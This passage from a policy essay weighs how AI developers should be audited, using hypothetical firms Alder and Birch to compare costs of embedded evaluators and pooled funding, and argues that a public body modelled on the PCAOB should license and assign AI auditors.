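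A substantive audit could catch this, since Elm would judge for itself whether Alder's model is safe. But Elm would then be deciding how much risk the public should accept, which is better left to a legislature or regulator. Even checking a model against a limit they set may be hard if the measure is new. To measure log-perplexity, for example, an auditor would first need a test text that no developer had trained on.

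Audits are better at evening out scrutiny between companies than at raising the standard. Applying the same rule to both companies would bring Birch some of the scrutiny that Alder already gets, but it could easily overcorrect. If each company took in six embedded evaluators, Alder would have one for every 1,000 employees, assuming it has 6,000, and Birch would have one for every 25, assuming it has 150. At $500,000 per evaluator, the team would cost 1.5% of Birch's $200 million revenue and about 0.006% of Alder's $47 billion.

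Gujarat paid its auditors from a central pool to keep them honest, but the same design can also make audits affordable for small developers. If both companies paid into one fund in proportion to revenue, Birch's share of the $6 million for the two teams would be about $25,000. The contributions would have to be compulsory, because otherwise Alder, which would be paying more than 99% of the bill, could threaten to stop whenever it disliked a report.

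Money alone won't produce enough auditors, and METR already has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If one small organisation checks several leading developers, its blind spots affect all of them. Governments could build their own teams, which Anthropic says might eventually replace private evaluators altogether. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) draws on nine auditing regimes in other industries to consider whether governments should do this work themselves. A public team wouldn't need Alder as a client, but it would have to compete with Alder's salaries to hire staff.

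### Who should license the auditors

SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, may set the qualifications for AI auditors. Its founders know better than almost anyone what an auditor needs to understand. But suppose an auditor fails a developer's newest model three months before the auditor's licence comes up for renewal. If that developer helped found the licensing body and pays a third of its budget, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, even if someone else assigned it the audit.

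American accounting offers a different model. After a series of corporate frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and only two of its five members may be accountants. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, whose standards would need final government approval. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, received a public suggestion for a similar board that would assess AI auditors' qualifications and rule on their conflicts of interest.

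SAFA could still draft the technical part of the licensing exam. A public body could then approve the exam, license anyone who passes it, and hear Birch's complaints about auditors as readily as Alder's. The founders could no longer remove an auditor they disliked, but they would keep most of their influence over what auditors have to know.

Licensing auditors would not settle who hires them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the 2002 law. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. If an AI licensing body is to prevent developers from doing the same, it will have to assign auditors as well as approve them. That is a strong reason not to let the leading developers control the body, because otherwise Alder would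 have a say in who reads Birch's secrets.
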